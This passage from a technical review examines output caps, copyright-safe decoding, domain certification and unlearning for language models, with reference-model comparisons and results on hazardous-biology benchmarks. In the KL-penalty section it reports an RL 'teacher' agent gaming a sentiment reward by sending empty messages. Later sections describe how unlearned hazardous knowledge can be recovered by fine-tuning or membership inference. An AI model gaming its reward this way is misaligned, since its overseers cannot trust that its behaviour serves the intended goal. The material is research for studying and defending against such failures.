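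Both models are deliberately contrived, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still protect well in many natural settings. Cohen also reviews some experimental evidence against it. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi repeatedly gave a capped image model the original caption of a protected picture and picked the output closest to the picture, which raised the probability of infringement from 0.40% for one attempt to 13.64%. However, they fixed the share of outputs to keep rather than the threshold k, so the original theorem doesn't directly apply to the model they attacked.

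### The clean-room definition

Cohen's alternative compares what a user produces after any number of prompts, rather than single responses. It is named after clean-room design, in which engineers who have never seen a product build a compatible one from a description of what it does. A user is blameless if, for every protected work, they would produce something substantially similar with probability at most β when using a model trained without that work or anything derived from it. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every blameless user copies any protected work with probability at most κ when using the real model.

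Differential privacy can provide this guarantee if the training data is what Cohen calls golden, meaning that at most one item derives from each protected work. Removing a work then changes at most one record, and the privacy bound covers everything the user later does with the model. If the data gives access to N protected works, the theorem guarantees a risk of about

κ = e^ε × N × β,

ignoring a small term for the chance that the privacy bound fails.

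The theorem multiplies β by e^ε × N, which is about 30 million for ε = 5 and 200,000 works. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can get β down to one in a million or one in a billion. At one in a billion, the risk is at most about 3%, but at one in a million the formula gives 30, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Cohen's illustration suggests that one in a million is enough for someone writing a wedding toast, but the theorem doesn't support that figure. Cohen calls it "hopeless" to assemble enough golden data to pre-train a large model, but thinks assembling tens of thousands of items is feasible, though expensive.

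The definition doesn't apply directly to hazardous knowledge, because it protects honest users from accidents, and attackers aren't honest users. Dangerous facts also rarely appear in only one document. But part of the proof holds for every user, blameless or not. Whatever a user is trying to produce, training the model on one extra document multiplies their chance of success by at most e^ε, apart from that small failure term. This is close to a mathematical version of uplift, because it compares what a person achieves with each of two models.

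### When the safe model is itself an imitation

So far the safe model has been trustworthy by assumption. In practice a developer often has only a learned imitation of the people or texts it trusts. Developers of chatbots commonly use reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn a reward, and add a penalty based on the KL divergence from a base model that imitates human text. The hope is that the system will then avoid anything wildly unlike what humans do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this hope can fail. (Their lead author is Michael Cohen, not Aloni Cohen.)

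Part of the problem is the direction of the comparison. Suppose the trusted humans never take a certain action, and the imitator gives it a probability of one in 1,000 because it cannot rule the action out. The humans' divergence from the imitator is tiny, about 0.0014 bits. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the humans, because the agent sometimes does what they never do. A safety guarantee would need a limit on the imitator's divergence from the humans, but good imitation makes the reverse divergence small. If every limit ran in the direction needed for safety, maximum divergences would add up, which also matters for chains of successive references.

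Their main theorem is about an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program that fits the human record so far and gives shorter programs more weight. One such program behaves like the humans until something unprecedented happens, then pursues the reward by any means. If the extra instructions take 50 bits, the imitator gives this program at least 2^−50 times the weight of the ordinary human-like program. An agent allowed to diverge from the imitator by up to 50 bits can therefore switch to pursuing the reward when the event occurs, and it stays within that limit however long it continues. More human data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

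To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Michael Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The open-weight model Mixtral played the student and was also the agent's base model. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent received that score as its reward. The agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) for the conversation.

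With the larger budget, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which earned a neutral score. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. Longer conversations didn't weaken the effect. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it judged the base model's teaching better than the trained teacher's 89% of the time with the larger budget and 85% with the smaller one.

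A budget of 10 nats lets the agent make a behavior about 22,000 times as likely as it is under the imitator, and the researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within its budget relative to the imitator but exceeded it relative to the people being imitated. The experiment supports only part of the theory, because Mixtral is not an ideal imitator and the silence was harmless.

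Their remedy is an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the humans and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks a human for help. If one of the models is correct, the imitator never overestimates how likely an action is, so an agent within k bits of the imitator is also within k bits of the humans. Vyas and colleagues take a minimum for much the same reason. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and the agent will sometimes have to stop and ask for help.

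### The asker's own knowledge as the reference

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses what the asker already knows as the reference, instead of a model. It measures how much a series of answers raises the asker's confidence in the right answer to a forbidden question, giving more weight to a gain that leaves the asker nearly certain. If the asker's confidence in the right answer rises from 25% to 90%, the measure is 0.9 × log₂(0.90/0.25), or about 1.7 bits. It is zero for an asker who was already 90% sure and stays so.

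This measure counts short facts that a copyright budget would ignore, and it covers several answers together, even if each looks harmless alone. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any mechanism that limits such leakage must make the model less useful, because honest users often need the same information. The reference also differs from person to person, so the same answer may be acceptable for an expert and forbidden for a novice, and a developer often cannot tell which of them is asking.

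## Experiments in generating text close to a safe model

Near access-freeness compares whole responses, but a language model has too many possible responses to list, so a practical method has to apply the cap one token at a time as the model writes. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, introduced such a method for copyright. It runs two models side by side. The "risky" model is strong, but its training data may include copyrighted books. The "safe" model is much weaker and was trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The combined system follows the risky model as closely as it can without exceeding a fixed budget for divergence from the safe model.

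### How Anchored Decoding picks a token

At each step, both models give every possible next token a probability. The method combines the two probabilities in a weighted geometric mean:

p(y) = safe(y)^(1−w) × risky(y)^w / Z.

The weight w lies between 0 (the safe model alone) and 1 (the risky model alone), and Z rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The method uses the largest w that keeps the KL divergence from the safe model within the budget for that token.

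Suppose the prompt is the opening of Donna Tartt's novel *The Goldfinch*, one of He and colleagues' examples, and the next word in the book is "tolling". The probabilities below are invented, and only three words are possible.

| Next word | Safe model | Risky model | Equal weights | Budget of 0.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tolling" (memorised) | 4% | 96% | 50% | 28% |
| "striking" | 48% | 2% | 25% | 36% |
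| "ringing" | 48% | 2% | 25% | 36% |
| Weight w | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Divergence from the safe model | 0 bits | 4.2 bits | 1.35 bits | 0.5 bits |

With equal weights, each word gets the square root of the product of its two probabilities, which is √(0.04 × 0.96), or about 0.196, for "tolling" and √(0.48 × 0.02), or about 0.098, for each of the others. Rescaling gives 50%, 25% and 25%. The divergence from the safe model is then 0.50 × log₂(0.50/0.04) + 2 × 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.48), or about 1.35 bits. If the budget is only 0.5 bits, w has to fall to about 0.35, which lowers the probability of "tolling" to 28%.

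That is still seven times the safe model's 4%, because the KL divergence limits an average. He and colleagues also derive a version that uses the maximum divergence. With the same 0.5-bit limit, no word could become more than 2^0.5 times as likely, so "tolling" would reach only 5.7%. In their tests, this version had a better trade-off between copying and fluency but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy.

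The divergence of a whole text is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so an allowance of k bits per token limits the total to k × T bits over T tokens. Where the two models agree, some of a fixed allowance would go unused, so the method carries the remainder forward. With an allowance of 0.5 bits, if the first three words use 0.1 bits each, the fourth word has 4 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.7 bits available. In the example, that is enough to raise the probability of "tolling" to 57%.

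The method reduces the starting budget for prompts that look memorised. It measures how much more probable each prompt token is under the risky model than under the safe model, averages the five largest gaps (in bits), and subtracts this average, the prompt's "debt", from the budget. With a debt of 6 bits and an allowance of 0.5 bits per token, the first 12 tokens come from the safe model alone. He et al. chose this design because they found that most copying starts early in a response.

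### Results on copyrighted novels

He and colleagues tested six pairs of models, combining three risky models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout) with two safe ones. One of the safe models is TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model that they trained themselves on 169.5 billion tokens of openly licensed text. Only TinyComma and Llama 3.1 split text into the same tokens, so for the other five pairs the method works on single bytes, which are roughly letters.

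The models continued passages from 16 copyrighted novels for up to 200 tokens, and six measures compared the results with the real books. For each measure, He and colleagues calculate

share of the copying gap closed = (risky − combined) / (risky − safe).

This score gives a system 100% if it copies as little as the safe model, even though the safe model's own overlap with the books isn't zero. That makes sense for copying, since any two English texts share some short phrases. Llama 3.1 alone matched an average of 10.7 words in a row, and TinyComma, the safe model, matched 1.7. A combined system that matches 3.5 has closed (10.7 − 3.5) / (10.7 − 1.7), or 80%, of the gap.

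The table gives results for that pair, with budgets converted to bits. The last column comes from a separate test in which the models wrote short biographies and a checker compared each claim with web search results.

| System | Budget per token | Budget for 200 tokens | Longest run of copied words | Biographical claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyComma alone | none | none | 1.7 | 9% |
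| Combined | 0.14 bits | 29 bits | 1.6 | 10% |
| Combined | 0.7 bits | 144 bits | 1.7 | 24% |
| Combined | 2.2 bits | 433 bits | 1.7 | 48% |
| Combined | 7.2 bits | 1,443 bits | 3.5 | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 alone | no limit | no limit | 10.7 | 52% |

He and colleagues require a method to close at least 75% of the copying gap before they compare it on quality, although the paper's headline claim is that their method closes "up to" 75%. At 2.2 bits per token, this pair closes at least 99% of the gap on all six measures and keeps most of the risky model's accuracy. It runs only about 1.1 times slower than Llama 3.1 alone because the safe model is small. The byte version makes Llama 3.1 about 1.5 times slower.

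At the loosest budget in the table, the guarantee cannot explain the drop in copying. If the safe model gave each token of a novel a probability of 1/32 on average, reciting 200 tokens with certainty would use 1,000 bits, well within the budget of 1,443. The system still closed about 80% of the gap, so the reduction must come from how it allocates the budget token by token. This result was measured only on these prompts, and a user who searched for better ones might extract more of the text.

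### Two equally capable models

Anchored Decoding needs a model that is known to be clean. *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) presents CP-Fuse, which avoids this requirement. Like the two-halves method of Vyas and colleagues, CP-Fuse combines two models that have learned from different protected works, so neither has to be clean overall.

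Abad and colleagues first show that a simple version, which takes the equal-weight geometric mean at every token, can fail. In the earlier example, equal weights make "tolling" the most likely word even though one model gives it a probability of only 4%. A system that always picks the most likely word would write it, and the same can happen at the next word. CP-Fuse therefore tracks the probability each model assigns to the text so far. If one model assigns a much higher probability, perhaps because it has memorised the passage, CP-Fuse shifts weight to the other model until the two probabilities are roughly balanced.

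To test this, Abad and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples each, making 50 passes through them so that the models would memorise them. In the 5% of Python outputs with the most copying, the memorising models reproduced around 1,400 characters in a row, the equal-weight version about 280 and CP-Fuse about 70. CP-Fuse also solved 47% of a set of programming problems, slightly more than either memorising model. So protection against copying doesn't have to make a model less useful, at least when both models are equally capable.

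CP-Fuse does much worse when the two models are unequal. In tests by He and colleagues on TinyComma and Llama 3.1, a pair it wasn't designed for, only 20% of the biographical claims were supported. CP-Fuse balances the two models even when this lowers quality, and it has no budget that a developer could raise. Like the two-halves method, it also assumes that the protected material can be split cleanly between the models.

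### Using a small model to keep a large one on topic

A narrow assistant, such as a medical chatbot, needs to know very little outside its subject. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use this to limit off-topic answers. They train a small "guide" model only on text about the permitted subject. A large general model L proposes an answer y of N tokens to the prompt x, and the system accepts it only if

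L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × guide(y).

If the answer fails, the system tries again, up to T times in total, and then declines to answer. An accepted answer must satisfy the inequality, and each attempt produces it with probability at most L(y|x). So the chance that the system ever gives the answer y is at most

T × 2^(kN) × guide(y).

The guide doesn't receive the prompt, so the bound holds for every prompt, including ones written to break the model's safeguards. For example, suppose k = 4, T = 1 and the answer has 20 tokens. If the guide assigns an off-topic answer an average probability of 1/1,024 per token, the bound is 2^80 × 2^−200 = 2^−120. If it assigns a medical answer 1/8 per token, the bound is 2^20, which restricts nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

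Emde and colleagues tested a medical system that combined the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with a 184-million-parameter guide. Llama 3 alone scored 73.4% on a set of medical questions. Requiring a bound of at most one in 100,000 on the probability of each off-topic answer in a sample lowered the score to 66.7%, because the system rejected some correct answers. A bound of one in ten billion lowered it to 47.7%. They estimate that a service answering ten requests a second would need a bound of about one in a billion to give a particular kind of unwanted answer no more than once a year.

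Each bound applies to one exact text, but a dangerous protocol can be worded in a vast number of ways. Bounding the chance that the model produces any of them would mean adding up the bounds for all of them, which Emde and colleagues consider intractable. Another limitation is that the probability the guide gives an answer doesn't depend on the question. It gives "Once a year" the same probability whether the question is about tax returns, where that is a good answer, or about showering, where it is a bad one.

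The method suits a tax or customer-service assistant better than one for biologists. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that in fields such as virology, hazardous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures. A guide that has learned ordinary virology might therefore assign fairly high probability to a hazardous answer, which the bound would then allow.

### From copying to hazardous capability

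He and colleagues propose using Anchored Decoding wherever a trusted model should limit a more capable one, including for safety policies, but their experiments concern copying. Their results suggest that a budget suited to copyright would do little to limit hazardous skill. At 2.2 bits per token, TinyComma and Llama 3.1 together solved 48.8% of a set of coding problems, compared with 1.8% for TinyComma alone and 50.6% for Llama 3.1 alone. By the formula used for copying, the system closed at least 99% of the gap between the two models in copying but less than 4% of the gap in coding skill.

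Picking up the risky model's facts and skills is a success for copyright, since anyone is free to use them, but it would be a failure for a safety cap. A test on hazardous tasks such as pathogen design could turn out differently from the coding test, but there is a general reason to expect the same problem. To recite a page, the system must follow the risky model on hundreds of tokens to which the safe model assigns low probability, while a fact may depend on only a few such tokens. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the safe model describes the South Korean singer IU as an American man. At 1.4 bits per token, the combined system gets her nationality right.

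A small per-token budget also adds up over a long answer. Half a bit per token over 1,000 tokens is 500 bits, far more than it takes to reveal one dangerous fact. Carrying unused budget forward makes the problem worse, because the system can accumulate it during harmless sentences and then use it to reveal one critical number.

Suppose the safe model would give some hazardous answer once in a million attempts. Keeping the capped model below about one in 1,000, even under the stricter maximum divergence, would require a budget of 10 bits for the whole response, or 0.01 bits per token for a 1,000-token response. The tightest budget that He and colleagues tested was 0.14 bits per token, about 14 times looser, and it already removed nearly all the benefit of the risky model, with only 10% of the biographical claims supported, against 9% for the safe model alone.

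A better safe model would reduce this drawback. If the two models differed only in hazardous knowledge, they would agree on most prompts, and even a tiny budget would rarely restrict a useful answer. A model trained on filtered data might come close. But a developer with such a model could release it alone, and would gain little from adding a risky one. The gain can be small even in practice. In the image generator of Golatkar and colleagues, the safe model scored 81.4 on a test of how well pictures match their descriptions, and the best protected combination scored 83.2. Anchored Decoding is most useful when the safe model is clean but weak, which is also when a tight budget harms its output most.

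The safe model must also lack the particular material that the method is meant to suppress. TinyComma's training data is openly licensed, which makes it a reasonable reference for copyright, but an openly licensed virology paper can still be dangerous. A large divergence between the models shows only that the risky model has learned something the safe one hasn't. He and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their method can suppress rare but legitimate facts. When they tested it on generating biographies, accuracy recovered more slowly for obscure people than for famous ones as the budget grew. In biology, the same limit would restrict all kinds of specialist knowledge, including what is needed to make vaccines as well as weapons.

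All three methods also leave the capability in the underlying models' weights, as *No More, No Less* (2026) notes of output filtering in general. None of them can therefore cap a model whose weights are released.

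## Unlearning experiments scored against a model that never saw the data

A cap that has to survive the release of a model's weights must change the weights themselves, and unlearning methods usually do this with a little extra training. The benchmarks TOFU and MUSE compare the result with a relative target, a model retrained without the data. A third benchmark, WMDP, uses an absolute target, the score that blind guessing would give. All three date from 2024, and researchers still use them.

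### TOFU and MUSE

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, so that no model could have learned the facts beforehand. They fine-tuned language models on all 200 authors. The task is unlearning 2, 10 or 20 of them. The reference is a copy of the same starting model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. Training it takes little compute because the invented authors appear only in the fine-tuning data, so the pre-training doesn't have to be repeated.

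For each question about a forgotten author, the benchmark computes

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of the right answer, reworded.

The probabilities include a correction for length. The rewording detects models that no longer reproduce the memorised sentence but retain the fact. For example, one question is about the genre of the invented author Carmen Montenegro. If a model trained on data about Montenegro gives "historical fiction" a probability of 0.60 and wrong answers such as "romance" an average of 0.15, its truth ratio is 0.25. A model trained without that data might give about 0.30 to each, for a ratio of 1.

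The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two models' ratios over all the forgotten questions. At every possible threshold, it finds the share of questions on which each model's ratio falls below that threshold, and it reports the largest gap between the two shares. It also gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. TOFU calls this p-value the forget quality, and a high value means the test does not detect a difference between the models. Two models trained on the same data scored 0.90, while a model trained on all the authors and one trained without 20 of them scored 2.4 × 10^−19.

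The p-value also depends on the number of questions. With the 400 questions about 20 authors, a p-value of 2.4 × 10^−19 corresponds to a gap of about 33 percentage points. With the 40 questions about two authors, the same gap would give a p-value of about 0.03, and a gap of ten points would give 0.99. A high p-value on the small task is therefore weak evidence that two models are alike.

None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the two-author task. On the larger tasks, the models with a high forget quality were no longer usable. Within months, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the two-author task.

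Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, used real text: the Harry Potter books, and BBC articles published after the release of the model they started from. One of their measures asks whether an outsider could tell that a model had trained on the deleted text. Models usually find text from their training data more familiar, meaning more probable, than other text. Let A be the chance that a randomly chosen deleted article looks less familiar to the model than a randomly chosen article it never saw. Then

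privacy leakage = (A for the unlearned model − A for the retrained model) / A for the retrained model.

A was 0.47 for the retrained model, close to the one half expected when neither article was in the training data. One unlearned model had an A of about 0.97, so its leakage was (0.97 − 0.47) / 0.47, or about 106%. The deleted articles were nearly always less predictable to this model than articles it had never seen, so an outsider could pick them out.

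The table gives some of the results for the news articles. The knowledge scores, out of 100, measure how much a model's answers overlap with the correct ones. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the deleted text less probable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes that text less probable, but is designed to keep the model closer to the original.

| Model | Knowledge of deleted articles | Privacy leakage | Knowledge of kept articles |
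|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 5.2% | 0 |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on kept articles | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| NPO, plus training on kept articles | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |

The retrained model scores 33.1 on articles it wasn't trained on, probably because a sensible guess shares words with the right answer. Plain gradient ascent scores zero on both these articles and the kept ones. The fourth model almost matches the retrained one on knowledge but differs greatly from it on privacy. Both gradient-ascent models would pass a cap on knowledge, yet neither resembles the reference. Lee and colleagues also found that models became less useful as the deleted set grew and with each further round of deletion. That is a bad sign for hazardous topics, which may be spread over thousands of documents.

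### WMDP and the 25% target

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) set out to measure hazardous knowledge that models had picked up in pre-training. Experts wrote four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000, and removed those containing sensitive information. *ICCU* (2026) reports 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The score is the share of right answers, and the goal of unlearning is 25%, the score expected from guessing.

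Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method, CUT, which alters a model's internal activations when it processes hazardous text. CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, which removed 89% of the model's 40.5-point lead over chance. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

Li and colleagues gave CUT a relative aim, which was to reduce the model to "a novice-like level of hazardous knowledge". They steered the model using the difference between prompts that call it a novice and prompts that call it an expert. But the benchmark compares the model's score with guessing, and a novice who has taken a biology course does better than guessing. Li and colleagues concede that CUT "unlearns too much", since it also removed introductory virology and computer security.

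### Why the two targets disagree

A definition that Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work on memorisation separates what a document taught a model from what the model would have known anyway:

memorisation = chance of a right answer after training with the document − chance after training without it.

The same subtraction works for a whole set of documents. Suppose a model scores 65% on a hazardous topic, a model retrained without the relevant papers scores 40%, and guessing gives 25%. The papers account for 25 points. The other 15 points above chance come from general science, which lets the retrained model work out some answers and rule out some wrong options. Unlearning that lowers the score to 25% must therefore also remove knowledge that the papers didn't supply.

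Chess experiments show how much a model can work out without direct training. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained a model on chess games but never trained it to predict the reply to a check. The legal reply it ranked highest matched the human player's move in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a normally trained model and 30% for picking at random. Other models, trained only on games without checks, came almost as close to their normally trained counterparts because they had learned from ordinary positions what a good move looks like.

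When the first model could choose any move, it put about half its probability on moves that ignore the check, compared with 2% for the normally trained model. When given a list of legal replies, it chose nearly as well as the normal model. WMDP's questions also list the possible answers, so a retrained model's score on them may overstate how much it could help someone who has no such list.

Aiming at chance can still be justified, because it requires no second model and a dangerous fact is just as useful to an attacker whether the model memorised it or worked it out. But biologists lose the model's help with ordinary virology, and a developer who measures only the distance to 25% cannot see how much they lose.

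Pushing a model below the reference can also reveal what the developer removed, as happened with the BBC articles. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a classifier to recognise unlearned models from their outputs. It was right more than 90% of the time, even when the prompts were unrelated to the removed topic, and it did better on larger models. *Seamless Deception* (2026) objects that the classifier may only be detecting damaged fluency, and that nobody had tested it on new topics or kinds of model. But the same paper reports that classifiers can recognise models that conceal knowledge without losing fluency, including on topics and models the classifiers hadn't encountered.

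In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) identified the individual examples that four unlearning methods had removed, with up to 99% accuracy across 258 models. This is a serious leak if the examples are patient records. It matters less for hazardous biology, because the broad topics are already widely known, but a list of the papers a developer chose to remove could still help an attacker decide what to read.

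Retraining doesn't prevent every leak either. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes how someone with access to both the original and the retrained model can extract the removed data. Developers can't recall an open-weight model, so the original usually remains available.

### How quickly the knowledge comes back

In 2024, two results suggested that CUT had actually erased knowledge. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the model's internal activations, and the classifiers did barely better than chance. An automated search for prompts that would bring the knowledge back also failed on the two questions they tried.

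Further training was a much harder test. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tried several well-known unlearning methods on hazardous biology, and none stopped a model from regaining the knowledge. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports that minimal fine-tuning can restore a model's original behaviour after it appears to have forgotten, and concludes that unlearning often suppresses information without erasing it.

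Since fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, the natural control is a model that never had the knowledge:

relearning advantage = training the never-trained model needs / training the unlearned model needs.

If the never-trained model needs ten million tokens to reach a certain level and the unlearned model needs one million, the advantage is 10. An advantage of 1 means the unlearned model learns no faster than the never-trained model, as one would expect if nothing useful remained.

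Marosi and Antal took chess models that had learned to answer checks and removed the skill, either by unlearning or by no longer training it. Models never trained on the skill, starting from the same score, needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as these models needed to relearn it. For a skill in writing molecules as strings of characters, the factor was 4 to 11. It was only 0.8 to 2.7 for a grammatical skill in web text, but there the removal had not brought the models down to the never-trained level. In chess models unlearned by gradient ascent, a dozen steps of training on positions that didn't involve the removed skill restored most of it, while never-trained models hardly changed. *Lost but not erased* (2026) finds a similar effect in speech models, which relearn a forgotten language faster than models never exposed to it learn it.

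Without the control, the same kind of test can make a method that worked look like a failure. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), image classifiers retrained without one class of pictures reached between 12% and 54% accuracy on it after the test, depending on the class. Classifiers that had unlearned the class by one common method reached between 13% and 54%, which is almost the same range, so their accuracy doesn't show that the method failed.

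Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found the same problem in TOFU, which three of them had helped to create. They fine-tuned a model that predates TOFU on questions about some of the invented authors, and its answers about the others improved as well. The invented authors are unrelated, so the questions must share patterns that give answers away. Feng and colleagues argue that tests should add as little information to the model as possible. They apply this to adversarial prompts too, because a long optimised prompt can hold about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to spell out the answers it seems to recover.

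*UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with a control model retrained without the deleted data, and the result varied with the dataset. The unlearned generators recovered less of the deleted class than the retrained model did on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces.

The relearning comparison still reveals more than a test score. Marosi and Antal looked at 207 training runs from models that all scored near chance and asked which would learn the skill with less training. Ranking by score put 53% of pairs in the right order, barely better than guessing. Ranking by a measure of how well a model at the same stage of general training would perform if it had learned the skill put 85% in the right order. A score near chance is therefore a poor guide to how close a model is to learning the skill.

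A relative test has a weakness, because the model that never saw the data learns it faster as its general ability improves. Marosi and Antal withheld the capitals of countries from 7-billion-parameter models. Partway through general training, the models needed 15% to 22% as many tokens to learn the capitals as a model starting from scratch. By the end they needed 1% to 2%. A made-up list of capitals took 12 times as much training as the true one, so the models were drawing on related knowledge as well as learning quickly. An unlearned model could match such a reference exactly and still be easy to teach. The comparison therefore shows whether unlearning worked, but not whether it would delay an attacker. That depends on how much training the attacker needs in absolute terms, which changes as models improve.

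### Distillation into a fresh model

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it to give unlearning the best possible chance of working. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference on both languages until the KL divergence between their outputs was close to zero.

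By any test of outputs, the bilingual model had now forgotten Korean. But when it and the reference model were both trained on Korean, it learned the language much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. The same thing happened when the skill to be forgotten was multiplication and division. Two models can thus give nearly the same answers but differ greatly in how quickly they learn a skill, which is a serious problem for any cap that compares only outputs. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) makes the related point that a model can pass output tests while its internal representations still differ from a retrained model's.

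The third model suggests a remedy. A developer can unlearn the knowledge in the usual way and then distil the result into a fresh model, which copies what the teacher does and has no old weights in which the knowledge could survive. Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version called UNDO, which only partly resets the weights:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise.

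With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the model starts again from random weights. Distillation then repairs the damage. Lee and colleagues measured resistance on a scale from 0% (ordinary unlearning) to 100% (a retrained model). More damage gave more resistance and took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the retrained model with 60% to 80% of the computation. It required labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it.

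These results come from models with about 100 million parameters. On WMDP, with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, UNDO made two unlearning methods more resistant but lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88%, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pre-training. For a leading model, even 60% of the cost of retraining would be an enormous sum. The method makes more sense for developers who already distil large models into small ones to cut running costs, since they would only have to add an unlearning step first.

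### Current methods on WMDP

The WMDP score no longer separates good methods from bad ones. *SAUL* (2026) tuned several methods on Zephyr-7B until their combined biology and cybersecurity scores were all within half a point of one another, at about 26%. On MMLU, however, Sharp Min-Max scored 53.5%, while a method designed to resist relearning scored only 41.4%.

Unlearning can lower a model's score to about chance without changing its weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects activations while the model runs, which lowers Zephyr's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% and its MMLU score by less than a point. This method could be useful on a company's own servers but would not protect an open-weight model.

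*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports clear progress on resistance to relearning. Its baseline, NPO, lowered Zephyr's biology score to 26%, but the heaviest relearning in the experiment brought it back to 63%, about where Zephyr started. When the paper's new method, BECON, was added to NPO, the score after the same relearning was 36%. Zephyr has no counterpart trained without the hazardous papers, so it is unclear how 36% compares with what such a model would score after the same relearning.

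Multiple-choice scores can also be misleading. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) notes that reordering the answer options can change the results. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) gives an example in which two unlearning methods both change a model's answer from the correct B to the incorrect D, although the two resulting models behave quite differently when they answer in their own words.

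Researchers have therefore begun to evaluate the measures used to score unlearning. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) put eight methods and ten measures into one framework so that others could compare both. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) covers models that process images as well as text. It trained one group of models with the target knowledge and another without it, then checked how well 13 measures could tell the groups apart. TOFU's truth ratio was the most robust measure overall, but three others separated the groups better, including the plain probability of the answer. The paper also recommends judging relearning against a model that never had the knowledge.

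### The missing reference for large models

A model that never saw the data is seldom available. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls retraining computationally infeasible for modern language models and notes that most evaluations use substitutes. TOFU and MUSE avoid full retraining by adding the knowledge in a short round of fine-tuning, so their "retrained" model only has to repeat that round without the data to be forgotten. Models learn hazardous biology during pre-training, however, from many documents that also teach them harmless science. The benchmarks with a proper reference therefore test an easier kind of forgetting, while WMDP, which tests the harder kind, has no such reference for the models people usually run it on.

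Even a developer with the money would need a list of the documents to leave out. Li and colleagues don't assume that anyone has one, because they want methods that remove a whole subject from limited examples.

One retrained model might also not be enough, since the formal definition of unlearning compares distributions of models. Maini and colleagues mention a 2023 competition for image models whose guidelines called for more than 500 copies to estimate those distributions, which they consider infeasible for language models. TOFU uses a single reference model and measures the truth ratio, partly because it should vary less between runs.

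The direct comparisons of relearning speed come from models far smaller than the leading ones. Marosi and Antal's models had up to 163 million parameters for chess and up to 300 million for web text, and Lee and colleagues' had about 100 million. Nobody yet knows whether a frontier model would regain removed knowledge 20 times faster than a counterpart that never saw the data, or only twice as fast. The filtered and unfiltered models of O'Brien and colleagues, with 6.9 billion parameters, are a rare case in which researchers trained a reference model for hazardous biology from scratch.

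## Experiments in training without the hazardous data

To train models without hazardous biology data, O'Brien and colleagues had to sort about 410 million web pages and another 89 million documents for the last stage of training. Experts could not read them all, so the team wrote a filter.

O'Brien and colleagues started from papers on dual-use biology that the makers of WMDP had collected. A language model picked out technical terms from 15,231 of these papers. Counting each term's occurrences in the dual-use papers and in papers on general biology, they kept a term only if at least 40% were in the dual-use papers. That left 6,178 terms. The filter flags any document that contains two or more of them. On a mixed set of test documents, it caught 98% of the dual-use ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were dual-use. A small classifier can then review the flagged documents and put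 the harmless ones back. Even with this review, filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

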